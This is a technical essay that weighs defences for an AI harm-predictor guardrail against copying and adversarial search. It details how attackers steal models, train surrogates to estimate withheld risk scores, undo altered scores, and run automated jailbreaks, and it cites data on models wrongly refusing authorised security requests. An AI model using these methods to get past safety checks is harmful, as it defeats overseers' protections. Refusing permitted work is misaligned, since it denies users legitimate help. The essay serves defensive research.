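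If the answer has no effect on the outcome, only the Predictor's original estimate $q$ meets the condition, and adding a random amount $n$ makes the released value wrong by exactly $n$. If the answer does affect the outcome, the error can be larger or smaller than $n$. Suppose hospital staff respond to warnings, so that raising the released log-odds by 1 lowers the actual log-odds of an accident by 0.5. Releasing $q+n$ then moves the actual log-odds to $q-0.5n$, so the released value is off by $1.5n$. For a self-fulfilling forecast, such as one that a bank will run out of cash, the actual log-odds might move by $0.5n$ in the same direction as the noise, leaving an error of only $0.5n$. Noise is therefore most misleading when people use a harm predictor for its intended purpose of preventing harm.

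Noise also creates a problem for the guardrail's calculation, even when the guardrail is exact. The guardrail calculates how much releasing $q$ would raise the odds of harm, but the system releases $q+n$. A falsely low number might lead someone to skip a precaution, and the calculation for $q$ would miss that danger. The system could draw the noise first and check $q+n$, but then the verdict would depend on chance again, and a user could benefit from asking repeatedly. It would be better to query the Predictor about the whole policy of releasing a random number near $q$, and make one decision for every number the policy might release. The 2026 paper doesn't define that kind of query. Its safety theorem also assumes a system that releases either the Predictor's answer or nothing, so the theorem would need restating before it covered noisy answers.

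Declaring the noise openly solves part of this. If the system tells users that it has added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, it isn't deceiving them, and careful users can allow for the error. An attacker learns the noise level too, but a defense against an adaptive attacker has to work even when the attacker knows it. Openly declared noise is compatible with an honest Predictor and with audits. But the released number still isn't the Predictor's estimate, so it doesn't meet the consistency condition and conflicts with the rule for released values as Bengio and colleagues wrote it.

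Releasing a range would fit Bengio and colleagues' design better. The system could use fixed bands, each 1 wide in log-odds, and report, for example, that a risk lies between 1 and 2.7 percent. That statement would be true by the Predictor's own estimate, and Bengio and colleagues already discuss making statements about ranges reliable by leaving room for the Predictor's error. A user who changed a plan's score by 0.1 in log-odds would see no difference about nine times in ten. But the edges of the bands would be exact, so a user could measure a plan's distance from an edge just as from the guardrail's threshold. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* counts less precise scores as a form of confidence masking and considers them unlikely to stop an attacker who needs only labels.

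## Altering predictions to stop the predictor being copied

Noise and withheld answers limit what a user can learn only while they are querying the provider's predictor. A user can also save the predictor's answers and train another model, called a surrogate, to reproduce them. The surrogate runs on the user's own computer, where it answers any number of questions without adding noise or withholding answers, and the provider cannot see what it is asked. To prevent this, the provider has to make the saved answers bad training data.

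### What a copy is worth

Security researchers call this copying model stealing or model extraction. The copier sends a service many inputs, records the answers and trains a model on the pairs. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied six image classifiers this way, with 50,000 queries each. Their strongest attack, Knockoff Nets, used pictures from outside the classifier's training collection. Its copy of a classifier for handwritten digits was 99.1 percent accurate, against 99.4 percent for the original. Its copy of a classifier for 200 kinds of birds was 65.1 percent accurate, against 80.4 percent for the original. They also cite an earlier attack that copied a commercial image service for as little as $30.

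A harm predictor should be harder to copy, because its estimates draw on broad knowledge that 50,000 numbers can't convey. But the copier can start from a freely available language model that already has much of this knowledge, just as Orekondy and colleagues started their larger copies from networks trained on other pictures. The copy also needs to work in only one field, such as attacks on software. If the free model already estimates harm nearly as well as the protected predictor, the copier gains little by copying the predictor, and the provider gains little by preventing it.

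Even a poor surrogate can be useful because the user can query it offline almost without limit. In the running example, suppose the surrogate's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the true scores. The plan it ranks highest out of a million would have an expected true score about 3.4 above the average plan's, or a 24 percent chance of harm if the average is 1 percent. The user would do equally well by picking the best of about 2,000 plans scored by the real predictor without noise. The user could then check a few of the surrogate's top plans with the real predictor.

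Training a surrogate also averages out random noise, even when the provider always adds the same noise to the same query. Suppose a plan's score depends on 100 features that each add or subtract a fixed amount, and the copier estimates these amounts from 10,000 noisy answers about different plans. With a noise level of 0.5, the noise left in the surrogate's scores for those plans is typically $0.5\sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.05$. Reaching that precision for a single plan by repeating the query would take 100 answers, each with fresh noise. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect for a digit classifier with uniform random noise added to its answers. The copy agreed with the original classifier 38 percentage points more often than the noisy answers did.

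A surrogate can also estimate the scores that the guardrail withholds. The copier trains it on the released scores and on which plans were blocked, then uses it to score the blocked plans. These estimates will be less reliable, because the training data includes no scores from the blocked range, but they may still rank the plans well enough for a harm-seeking search.

To help find harmful plans that pass the guardrail, a copy of the predictor has to share the original's mistakes. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *ModelGuard* that a copy can reveal a model's weaknesses and so help later attacks on the original. Lee and colleagues found that the probabilities from a copy trained only on labels resemble the original's less closely, so this danger may be smaller for such a copy.

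### Prediction poisoning

At each training step, a copier adjusts the surrogate's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to bring the surrogate's answer closer to the recorded one. Orekondy and colleagues' defense alters the recorded answer so that this adjustment moves the weights in a wrong direction.

Let $y$ be the classifier's true answer, a list of probabilities for $K$ labels, and let $\tilde y$ be the altered answer. Let $G$ be a table with one row per label, where each row gives the change to the surrogate's weights that would most quickly raise the logarithm of that label's probability. With the usual training method, the true answer moves the weights in the direction $G^\top y$ and the altered answer moves them in the direction $G^\top\tilde y$. The defender solves

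$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|_2}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

subject to

$$\tilde y_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k\tilde y_k=1,\qquad \|\tilde y-y\|\le\epsilon$$

Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction, so the objective grows with the angle between the two updates. The first two constraints keep $\tilde y$ a valid list of probabilities, and the third limits how far it can be from the unaltered prediction. A stricter version, MAD-argmax, also requires the most likely label to stay the same.

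For each query, the system goes through these steps:

1. It computes the true answer $y$.
2. It estimates $G$ with a stand-in for the surrogate, because the defender can't see the copier's model. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best.
3. It considers the $K$ extreme answers that put all the probability on one label, and picks the one that would turn the update furthest.
4. It mixes this extreme answer with the true one, using as much of it as the limit $\epsilon$ allows, and releases the mixture.

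On the handwritten digits, the defense lowered the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1 to 69.8 percent and the accuracy of another attack's copy from 87.3 to 35.7 percent, while the classifier itself lost less than one percentage point. On the birds, the Knockoff Nets copy fell from 65.1 to 41.9 percent when the classifier lost 2 points. Random noise was much less efficient. When Orekondy and colleagues added it to the log-odds, as in the running example, the copy fell below 70 percent only after the classifier had lost more than 40 points of accuracy.

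Repeating queries didn't help the copier, and neither did cropping or flipping the pictures. The wrong direction is the same every time, so averaging can't cancel it.

The defense turned individual updates less than these results might suggest. In a test where the defender knew the surrogate's exact weights, it turned them by about 25 degrees on average at settings that kept the classifier usable. An update turned by 25 degrees still makes 91 percent as much progress in the right direction as an unaltered one. The damage comes from many such errors over a whole training run.

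### Other ways to alter the answers

Lee and colleagues' defense needs no model of the copier. It passes each probability $y$ through a fixed curve, which they call the reverse sigmoid:

$$\hat y = a\left(y-\beta\left[s(\gamma\operatorname{logit}y)-\tfrac12\right]\right)$$

Here $s$ converts log-odds back to a probability, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the size and shape of the change, and $a$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The curve lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. It also has humps, so two different true probabilities can produce the same released one. On CIFAR-10, altering the probabilities this way cut the copy's agreement with the original from 82 to 40 percent, while the protected classifier's accuracy fell from 75 to 73 percent.

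Lee and colleagues also report that the defense can force a copier to use up to 64 times as many queries. That figure comes from the handwritten digits, where a copier who used the undefended probabilities needed 300 pictures to reach 97 percent agreement, and one who used only the top label needed 19,200 to reach 96 percent. On CIFAR-10, a copier who discarded the probabilities needed only four times as many queries.

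Adaptive misinformation instead gives wrong answers only to suspicious inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that copiers who lack realistic data send inputs unlike those the classifier learned from, and that the classifier is usually less confident about such inputs. When its highest probability falls below a threshold, their system switches to a second model trained to be wrong. Honest users who send familiar inputs get the classifier's unaltered answer, and the defense adds less computation than the original model uses. For a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers, the copy's accuracy was 14.3 percent, compared with 63.6 percent under prediction poisoning, with about the same loss in the classifier's own accuracy.

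Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, developed a faster and more flexible version of prediction poisoning called gradient redirection. The defender chooses a direction $z$ in which to push the surrogate's weights, and solves

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^\top\tilde y,\,z\rangle$$

under the same kinds of constraints. The system ranks the labels by how far each would push the weights along $z$, then moves probability from the lowest-ranked labels to the highest until it reaches the limit. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible answer for the stand-in model. They use the same $z$ for every query, so that the pushes add up instead of cancelling.

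They then compared the defenses on CIFAR-10 against a copier with realistic pictures. Without a defense, the copy misclassified 9.0 percent of the test pictures. The table shows the copy's error rate when each defense was set to lower the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point, or to change the released probabilities for each picture by a given total on average.

| Defense | Costs 1 point of accuracy | Total change of 0.1 | Total change of 0.5 |
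|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | not compared | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4% | 9.5% | 15.5% |

Gradient redirection did best overall, but its stand-in model trained on the copier's own queries, an advantage that a real provider may not have. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that these queries had all arrived in one batch before the copier started training.

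The copier's data mattered as much as the defense. In the test with birds, adaptive misinformation beat gradient redirection when the copier used unrelated pictures. With each defense lowering the predictor's accuracy by one point, the copy's error rate was 64.7 percent under adaptive misinformation and 57.9 percent under gradient redirection. When the copier used realistic pictures of birds, the two defenses were almost equal. Kariyappa and Qureshi's striking result with the flowers therefore depends on the copier having no suitable pictures.

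### When the answer is a single probability

Accuracy figures leave out much of the damage these defenses would do to a harm predictor, whose users need the probability itself. Raising the predicted risk from 1 to 6 percent also lowers the probability of no harm by 5 percentage points, for a total change of 0.1. That is the smallest total in the table, and it raised the copy's error by at most half a point under any of the defenses. The same change adds 1.8 to the log-odds, far more than the running example's noise level of 0.5. The comparison with image classifiers is rough, since a copied harm predictor can rank plans badly without getting more labels wrong. Still, a change that counts as small for image classifiers would ruin most checks for rare harms.

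The reverse sigmoid can make very different risks look alike. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, which are within the range Orekondy and colleagues tested, a true risk of 0.1 percent becomes 15.1 percent, 1 percent becomes 11.7 percent, and 10 percent becomes 15.4 percent, so someone who sees about 15 percent cannot tell whether the real risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. The test closest to a harm predictor is Lee and colleagues' test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The defense left the predictor's accuracy at 81 percent and cut the copy's agreement with it from 84 to 60 percent, but the released probabilities were wrong by 39 percentage points on average.

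Prediction poisoning loses most of its power for a different reason. Suppose the surrogate currently estimates a risk of $F$, and write $\nabla f$ for the change to its weights that most quickly raises its log-odds. If the predictor's true estimate is $p$ and the system releases $\tilde p$, the two possible updates are

$$(p-F)\,\nabla f \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\tilde p-F)\,\nabla f$$

The possible updates to the surrogate all lie along the same line, so the system can make an update longer or shorter, or reverse it, but can't turn it by 25 degrees. To reverse an update, the system has to release a number on the other side of the surrogate's current estimate from the true risk. If the true risk is 1 percent and the surrogate estimates 20 percent, the system has to release more than 20 percent. If the system can alter its predictions only slightly, it can reverse updates only once the surrogate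 is already nearly right.

The defense may still have an effect across many queries, because lengthening some updates and shortening others changes the direction of their sum. Gradient redirection uses this effect directly. When the predictor outputs a single probability, the method raises or lowers each answer by the full amount allowed, depending on which change pushes the surrogate's weights along $z$.

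If the copier fits the surrogate by least squares, altering the answers shifts the surrogate's scores for the queried plans by no more than the size of the alterations, with both measured as root mean squares. In the example with 100 features and 10,000 queries, random noise of 0.5 causes an error of only 0.05, because most of the noise doesn't fit any pattern in the features. Deliberate alterations of the same size can follow such a pattern and cause an error of 0.5.

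Deliberate changes can therefore do this copier ten times as much damage as random ones, but an honest user who receives answers altered by 0.5 also has an error of 0.5. The defender gains an advantage only by altering honest users' answers less than the copier's. The result holds for a simple surrogate and for plans like those in its training data. A neural network might learn worse from altered answers, and a search may lead to unusual plans where the surrogate's errors are larger.

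Altering the predictions may also make every score the copy gives wrong without disrupting a search, because shifting all the scores equally leaves the plans in the same order. To stop searches, a defender has to make the copy misrank plans, not just score them inaccurately.

### Copiers who ignore the numbers

The easiest way to get around altered probabilities is to discard them and train on the most likely label. Lee and colleagues tested several attacks on their own defense, the reverse sigmoid, using CIFAR-10. A copier who knew about the reverse sigmoid and built it into the copy reached only 10 percent agreement with the original, and one who trained a network to undo it reached 22 percent. A copier who used only the top label reached 78 percent, close to the 82 percent possible without any defense.

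Orekondy and colleagues found the same weakness in every defense they tested that preserves the top label, including their own MAD-argmax. Their main defense sometimes changes the label, so it lowered the accuracy of a copy trained only on labels by 9 percentage points, but training on labels alone was still the copier's best way around it. Mazeika and colleagues found that training on labels alone usually worked less well against gradient redirection than training on the altered probabilities, although its accuracy fell less as the defender made larger changes.

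A harm predictor's top label at a threshold of 50 percent would give a copier little information, since most plans score far below that threshold. The guardrail's verdict is more useful to the copier. Exact verdicts are reliable training labels, and altering the scores does not affect a surrogate trained only on verdicts.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) studies how few of a predictor's labels someone needs to copy it. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose whether a plan passes depends only on whether a single number is above or below a cutoff. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range, locate the cutoff to within a thousandth of the original range, whereas a learner given random examples needs on the order of a thousand.

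Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a service that sometimes gives a random wrong label. Their targets were halfspaces, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Without a defense, copying most of them cost $0.09 in queries to Amazon's prediction service. Random wrong labels raised the cost to $3.65. At the listed price of $0.0001 per query, that is about 36,500 queries instead of 900. The higher cost is still trivial for anyone with a serious purpose, and the researchers conclude that changing labels with a small, constant probability doesn't work.

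If the service gives the wrong verdict a tenth of the time, independently for each query, a copier can repeat each query five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that varying the error rate with the query hindered active learners more than a constant error rate did, but an ordinary learner using a fixed set of examples could still copy the model. They take this to suggest that preventing copying may require giving up accuracy. Their figures are for halfspaces, which are much simpler than a harm predictor, so the figures don't carry over.

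### Copiers who recover the original answers

A copier who wants the probabilities can try to undo the changes to them before training. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack with one part that detects whether a service alters its answers and another that recovers the original answers. The attack can be added to existing copying methods.

Tang and colleagues worked out the best way for an attacker who knows the defense to recover the model's original answer. In principle, the attacker lists every answer the model might have given, runs the defense on each, and keeps those that produce the released answer. The average of these matching originals is the guess that minimizes the expected squared error. No computer can list every possibility, so they tried only answers close to the true one. This gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, which makes the test of the defense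 more severe.

They designed one version of their defense to leave this attacker as uncertain as possible. For $N$ queries and $C$ labels, let $Y$ be the true answers, $\hat Y$ the released ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction. Then

$$\mathbb E\|\tilde Y-Y\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right)$$

where $h$ measures how uncertain the true answers remain after someone has seen the released ones. No recovery method can beat this bound, and Tang and colleagues report that their defense protected better than earlier ones against attackers who try to recover the answers, with less loss of usefulness.

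The bound applies to honest users as well. In the running example, for a single answer with a noise level of 0.5 and the usual spread of true scores, the right side of the bound is 0.2, so the best possible reconstruction has a typical error of 0.45. A harm predictor provides only the number, so an honest user with one answer can't remove this uncertainty any more than a copier can.

A copier with thousands of answers can reconstruct each true score more accurately than a person who asked a single question, because the uncertainty $h$ covers the whole set together and answers about related plans help to explain one another. Protection that looks equally strong against both on one answer therefore favors the copier as answers accumulate, unless the defender's changes follow a pattern that the copier can't separate from the true scores.

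### Language models and written answers

In their original form, some of these defenses are impractical for language models. A language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing from tens of thousands of possible pieces, each of which counts as a label. Orekondy and colleagues' method needs a separate calculation for every label. It raised the time per answer from about 4 to 447 milliseconds for 200 kinds of birds, and would be far slower for a whole vocabulary. Gradient redirection avoids this by computing only the combined effect along $z$. Mazeika and colleagues say this takes roughly three more runs of the stand-in model, regardless of the number of labels.

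When Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2022, providers used a simpler method, which was to withhold most of the model's probabilities. OpenAI released only 2 percent of those available, and AI21, another language-model company, released 0.03 percent. Mazeika and colleagues object that this also hides the model's uncertainty from honest users and outside investigators. The method can't be applied to a harm predictor that releases only one probability, because there are no others to withhold.

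A defender can reword a written answer without changing the facts it states, which isn't possible with a bare number. A system could therefore generate several versions of an answer and release the one that would be least useful for training a surrogate. Mazeika and colleagues describe a similar, earlier defense for machine translation, which generates several candidate outputs and chooses the one that most disrupts the copier's training. If a harm predictor explained its estimates in words, it could vary the explanation without making the estimate false.

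Wording explanations so that they are hard to learn from would suit Scientist AI's requirement of honesty better than altering probabilities, but it would protect only the explanations. Someone copying the predictor could ignore the text and train on the probabilities. The explanations might also be hard for people to follow, and nobody has tested this on explanations of risk.

### Do copiers ask different questions?

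Altering every answer also hurts honest users, so the best hope is to alter only the copier's answers. Adaptive misinformation tries to do this, but it assumes that the copier's questions will look unfamiliar. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a different defense, calls this assumption increasingly unreliable, and Tang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption in practice.

Altering predictions looks like an even weaker defense for a harm predictor. Someone copying a bird classifier may struggle to find suitable photographs, but someone copying a harm predictor can ask a language model to write thousands of ordinary proposals to install software, move files or order supplies. Even image classifiers can be copied without real photographs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that recent attacks generate their own data and that existing defenses work poorly against them.

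Honest users may also ask unfamiliar questions. A safety check matters most when an AI agent proposes something nobody has tried, and researchers who test the predictor for failures submit unusual plans on purpose. If the system answers unfamiliar questions with misinformation, it will mislead these users about the plans they most need to understand. Kariyappa and Qureshi's signal of unfamiliarity would be particularly unsuitable. It treats a prediction near 50 percent as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but a harm predictor may give that number because the plan is dangerous.

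A detector could look for something other than low confidence, but even a good one would often flag honest users. Suppose one query in 100 comes from a copier, and the detector flags 90 percent of copiers' queries and 2 percent of honest users' queries. About 69 percent of the false answers would then go to honest users.

Those users might not notice. Kariyappa and Qureshi note that a copier could recognise true answers by their high confidence and train on those alone. They suggest hiding the difference by making the true answers less confident or the false ones more confident. On a harm predictor, the first option would distort the true answers, and with the second, a hospital could receive a prediction that a dangerous software change is almost certainly safe. An exact internal guardrail would still block the change if its risk was above the threshold, but not if the risk was lower and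 the hospital would still have wanted to avoid it.

Copiers and honest users may still differ in which scores they need. A copier who wants to learn about dangerous plans needs many scores just below the threshold, because the guardrail withholds those above it, while routine checks mostly concern actions that score far below it. A provider could alter only the scores just below the threshold and leave routine answers exact. The copier would get worse information about the plans most useful to them, but so would honest users with borderline plans. Individual questions from the two groups could be identical, so the provider would need to know who the users are or what else they have asked to tell them apart.

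## Altering predictions to mislead the search itself

Prediction poisoning degrades copies trained on the predictor's answers. Altered scores can also mislead a user who is still querying the predictor by making each small improvement to a plan look like a setback. The system keeps every verdict correct and changes only the scores that the user compares.

### Making progress look like failure

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, developed this defense for image classifiers. An attacker keeps a change to the image only if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the next-highest score.

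The defense divides the scale of possible leads into bands and flips each lead around the middle of its band. If $l$ is the true lead and $c$ is the middle of the band, the system aims to release

$$l' = c-\alpha\,(l-c)$$

In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues used bands 6 wide and set $\alpha$ to 1. In the band from 0 to 6, a true lead of 5 appears as 1 and a lead of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who cuts the true lead from 5 to 4 sees the reported lead rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. Only a change large enough to reach the next band looks like progress. No band crosses zero, so the top label stays the same.

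On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 2,500 queries left an undefended classifier correct on 0.09 percent of pictures. Flipping the scores raised that to 80.6 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for adversarial training and 49.2 percent for pixel noise. Accuracy on unattacked pictures stayed at about 94.8 percent. Against QueryNet, an attack that trains its own copies of the classifier as it searches, the defended classifier was correct on only 49.6 percent of pictures.

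### Why calibration can survive

Chen and colleagues also wanted honest users to get accurate confidence scores. Their system looks for scores that show the misleading lead and also give the top label the confidence that temperature scaling would give it. With this method, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points, while pixel noise raised it to 6.3.

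Both goals are possible because an image classifier releases many numbers. The lead depends only on the top two scores, but the top label's confidence depends on all of them. With ten labels and a lead of 3, that confidence can be anywhere from 69 to 95 percent, depending on the other eight scores. The improvement in calibration is also partly due to temperature scaling, which the undefended classifier didn't get. And calibration is an average over many pictures, so it can be good even when the system puts two similar pictures in the wrong order.

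A harm predictor that releases a single probability doesn't have this freedom. With only two outcomes, harm and no harm, the lead is the log-odds, so any change to the lead also changes the probability. If a band 6 wide in log-odds ended at a threshold of 1 percent, it would start at 0.0025 percent, and a plan with a risk just under 1 percent would appear to have a risk of about one in 40,000.

### Attackers who change direction

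An attacker who suspects that the scores are reversed can do the opposite of what they suggest. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 81.4 to 57.3 percent when the attacker kept the changes that seemed to make the attack worse. They then replaced the straight lines with a wave, so that the released lead sometimes moves the right way and sometimes the wrong way. This kept accuracy at 78.3 percent under the ordinary attack and 76.4 percent under the reversed one. They also argued that real attackers wouldn't know which defense they faced and would need queries and effort to find out.

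Fu and colleagues retested both versions on ImageNet with 2,500 queries. One of their attacks reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. Another sometimes accepts a worse score to escape dead ends, but does so less often as the attack goes on. The table shows how many pictures one network still labelled correctly.

| Defense | Ordinary attack | Reverses when stuck | Sometimes accepts worse scores |
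|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Pixel noise of 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| Flipped scores | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Wave | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense, fixed | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

The paper's own Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9 percent, but the attack that produced that figure is weak. It left even the undefended network correct on 58.1 percent of pictures, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense would withstand a better adaptive attack.

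Fu and colleagues also proved a bound for the random version of their defense. For an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements, the chance of success is at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries. Here $\tau$ is the width of a band, $\epsilon$ limits how far one step can move the true lead, and $p$ is the chance that the system uses the higher of its two altered values. With bands 6 wide and $p$ at one half, the bound is 0.05 percent for steps of up to 0.5 but 50 percent for steps of up to 3. A user who rewrites a whole plan can take steps that large.

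A user who knows the settings can run the formulas backwards to recover the true scores, so they don't need to change how they search. Flipping a flipped score again gives back the original. In the Dashed Line Defense, the two altered values come from separate parts of each band, so the user can tell from a single answer which one the system used and work out the true score. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a released lead of 1.2 can only come from a true lead of 2. The wave is harder to undo, because up to three true leads in a band can give the same released lead.

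If the provider of a harm predictor publishes the settings of a reversible defense, anyone can recover the true scores. If it keeps the settings secret, users who send thousands of queries are the most likely to work them out, while a hospital that asks one question gets a false score.

Attackers can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. Chen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues each say that their own defense doesn't apply to such attacks, which Chen and colleagues considered too slow to matter much. With small permitted changes to the picture, 2,500 queries of a label-only attack called RamBo hardly affected an undefended classifier. But with the largest permitted change, RamBo left it correct on only 10.4 percent of pictures. The defended classifier was still correct on 63.5 percent under the Square attack, which uses scores. The defense hardly ever changes a label, so RamBo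 would probably have done about as much damage to the defended classifier, and an attacker allowed changes of that size would do better without the scores.

### The conflict of direction

Narrower bands would distort a harm predictor's scores less. In the running example, suppose the bands are 1 wide in log-odds and one of them runs from 0.37 percent to the 1 percent threshold. A plan with a risk of 0.9 percent then appears as about 0.4 percent, and vice versa. The typical error is 0.58 in log-odds, close to the noise level of 0.5 used so far.

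Noise of 0.5 puts two plans that differ by 0.1 in the wrong order 44 percent of the time. The bands do so about 90 percent of the time, because such plans usually fall in the same band. This makes the bands much worse than noise for a user who trusts the scores, but much better for a user who knows about the bands, who can reverse each comparison and be right about 90 percent of the time.

Honest users are likely to trust the scores, so reversed scores steer the toxicologist to the more dangerous of two storage methods, whereas noise makes the choice between them unreliable.

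Flipping the scores also understates the risk of the more dangerous half of each band. The provider could avoid this by adding 1 to every released score, so that no score is below the true one. Scores would then be too high by 1 on average and would still be in the wrong order within each band.

The direction of a harm predictor's error determines who suffers from it, so harm predictors raise this problem in a form that image classifiers don't. The table assumes that both the guardrail and its users rely on the altered score.

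| Altered score | Harm-seeking search | Guardrail-passing search | Honest safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan, understated | Hindered: the plan looks useless | Helped: the plan may pass | Misses a real danger |
| Harmful plan, overstated | Helped: the plan stands out more | Hindered: the guardrail blocks the plan | Right verdict, but the risk looks too high |
| Harmless plan, understated | Helped slightly: the user discards it sooner | Little effect: the user wants a harmful plan | Right verdict, but the risk looks too low |
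| Harmless plan, overstated | Hindered: the plan is a false lead | Little effect | False alarm |

Shifting risk predictions in one direction cannot defend against both a search for plans the predictor rates as harmful and a search for harmful plans that pass a guardrail. Understating a harmful plan's risk is the only way to hide it from the first search, but that is the one error a safety check must not make. Overstating the risk of harmful plans protects the check and hinders the second search, but it also helps the first search find them.

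Even if the guardrail uses the unaltered score, people who read the released scores may skip a precaution because a 0.9 percent risk is reported as 0.4 percent.

### Planting false leads

Overstating the risk of harmless plans is the only alteration in the table that hinders a search for harmful plans without hiding any danger. The more false leads the provider needs, the more false alarms honest users get. In the running example, about 2.3 percent of plans have a true risk above 6.9 percent. If the system gives equally high scores to another 2.3 percent, chosen at random from the rest, half of the plans that look dangerous will be false leads. To raise that share to nine in ten, it has to overstate the risk of about 21 percent of the less dangerous plans, so honest users with such plans would get a false alarm about one time in five.

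False leads work best when each plan takes a lot of time or money to test. If nine out of ten leads were false, somebody who had to synthesise a chemical to test each one would lose a lot of time, but somebody who could check them with another AI model, or on a copy of the target software, would lose much less. The altered predictions also have to stay the same when the user rewords a plan, or a few rewordings would expose them.

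### Misleading answers from language models

Researchers have tried a similar idea on chatbots. Many jailbreak attacks now run automatically: one AI model writes a request, a second judges the chatbot's reply, and the first uses that judgment to write a better request. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that a refusal helps such an attack by showing it what to change. Their system, ProAct, replaces refusals with replies that look like successful jailbreaks but contain nothing useful, so that the attack stops too early. It works in three steps:

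1. A model checks whether the chatbot refused the request. If it didn't, the user gets the original answer.
2. After a refusal, another model receives a short summary of the request and writes a fake reply on the same topic. Many of these replies consist of meaningless text that looks like coded instructions.
3. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful, and the second keeps revising it until it does or until it runs out of attempts.

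Zhao and colleagues ran four attacks on six chatbots, using four collections of harmful requests. The largest fall in an attack's success rate was from 94 percent to zero. Averaged over the attacks and collections, the fall ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which had already resisted most attacks, to 61 points for Qwen-7B, a small model. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads its requests over a whole conversation, was harder to stop. On one collection, its success rate against Qwen-7B fell only from 97 to 78 percent.

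The success rates came from the attack programs' own reports, and no people judged the replies. A program that accepts a fake reply should report a success, so the figures must also depend on some way of telling fake successes from real ones, and they are only as reliable as that method. The programs also stopped at the first reply their judge accepted, whereas a person who wanted working instructions would notice that the coded text meant nothing and keep trying.

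The evidence that attackers learn from refusals is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues studied an attack called PAIR against a filter that refuses suspicious requests. They report that 12 percent of attacks had succeeded after one attempt, 80 percent after four and all after five. But they describe the sample as successful attacks, so the figure seems to reach 100 percent because of how they chose the sample. Even an attacker who learned nothing from refusals would succeed more often with five attempts than with one.

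To measure the effect on ordinary users, Zhao and colleagues gave two of the chatbots a standard test of following instructions, and the scores didn't change. This is unsurprising because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and chatbots seldom refuse such instructions. The test doesn't cover the users at risk, whose legitimate requests the chatbot wrongly refuses.

Two papers from 2026 develop the same approach. *HoneyTrap* describes a group of AI models that answer suspicious requests with delays and misleading replies to waste the attacker's time and computing power. *HoneyRoute* describes a system that sends requests that look malicious to a separate decoy model. It tests how accurately the system detects malicious requests, whether an attacker would notice the decoy, and how much delay ordinary users face. Nobody seems to have compared how refusals and plausible false answers affect honest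 users whom a system mistakes for attackers.

### Can attackers check the answers?

A false answer works only as long as the attacker believes it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind automated cyberattacks, cites a test of an AI hacking agent called Rouxii. The agent recognised decoy computer systems 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for, but only 19 percent of the time when they didn't. Deception may therefore work well against attackers who don't expect it and badly against adaptive ones.

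Defenders reply that even an attacker who checks every answer loses time. Zhao and colleagues add that an ordinary filter has to detect the attack at every attempt, while a false answer may end the attack after a single detection. Both replies apply to a harm predictor if checking is slow. A false answer barely delays a user who can quickly test a plan on a copy of the target.

A harm predictor's answers are also easier to check against each other than a chatbot's. A plan with three steps can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, and its chances of success and failure must add up to 100 percent. If the system understates the danger of a plan but answers questions about its parts truthfully, the user can spot the contradiction. To be convincing, it has to understate the danger in all the related answers.

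A provider that hides dangerous plans convincingly would be producing coordinated underestimates of harm on purpose. This would undermine the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, which relies on such underestimates being unlikely to arise by accident. Auditors who found them in the released answers would have to work out whether they came from the defense or from the Predictor.

### Honest users who get false answers

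Safety systems often mistake honest users for attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 requests to AI models from an authorised network-defense competition. The models refused 291 of them (12.2 percent). They refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one defense made a model refuse more than half of a set of safe requests written to resemble dangerous ones. If the models in the competition had given false answers instead of refusing, people defending a network would have received bad advice in response to 291 requests.

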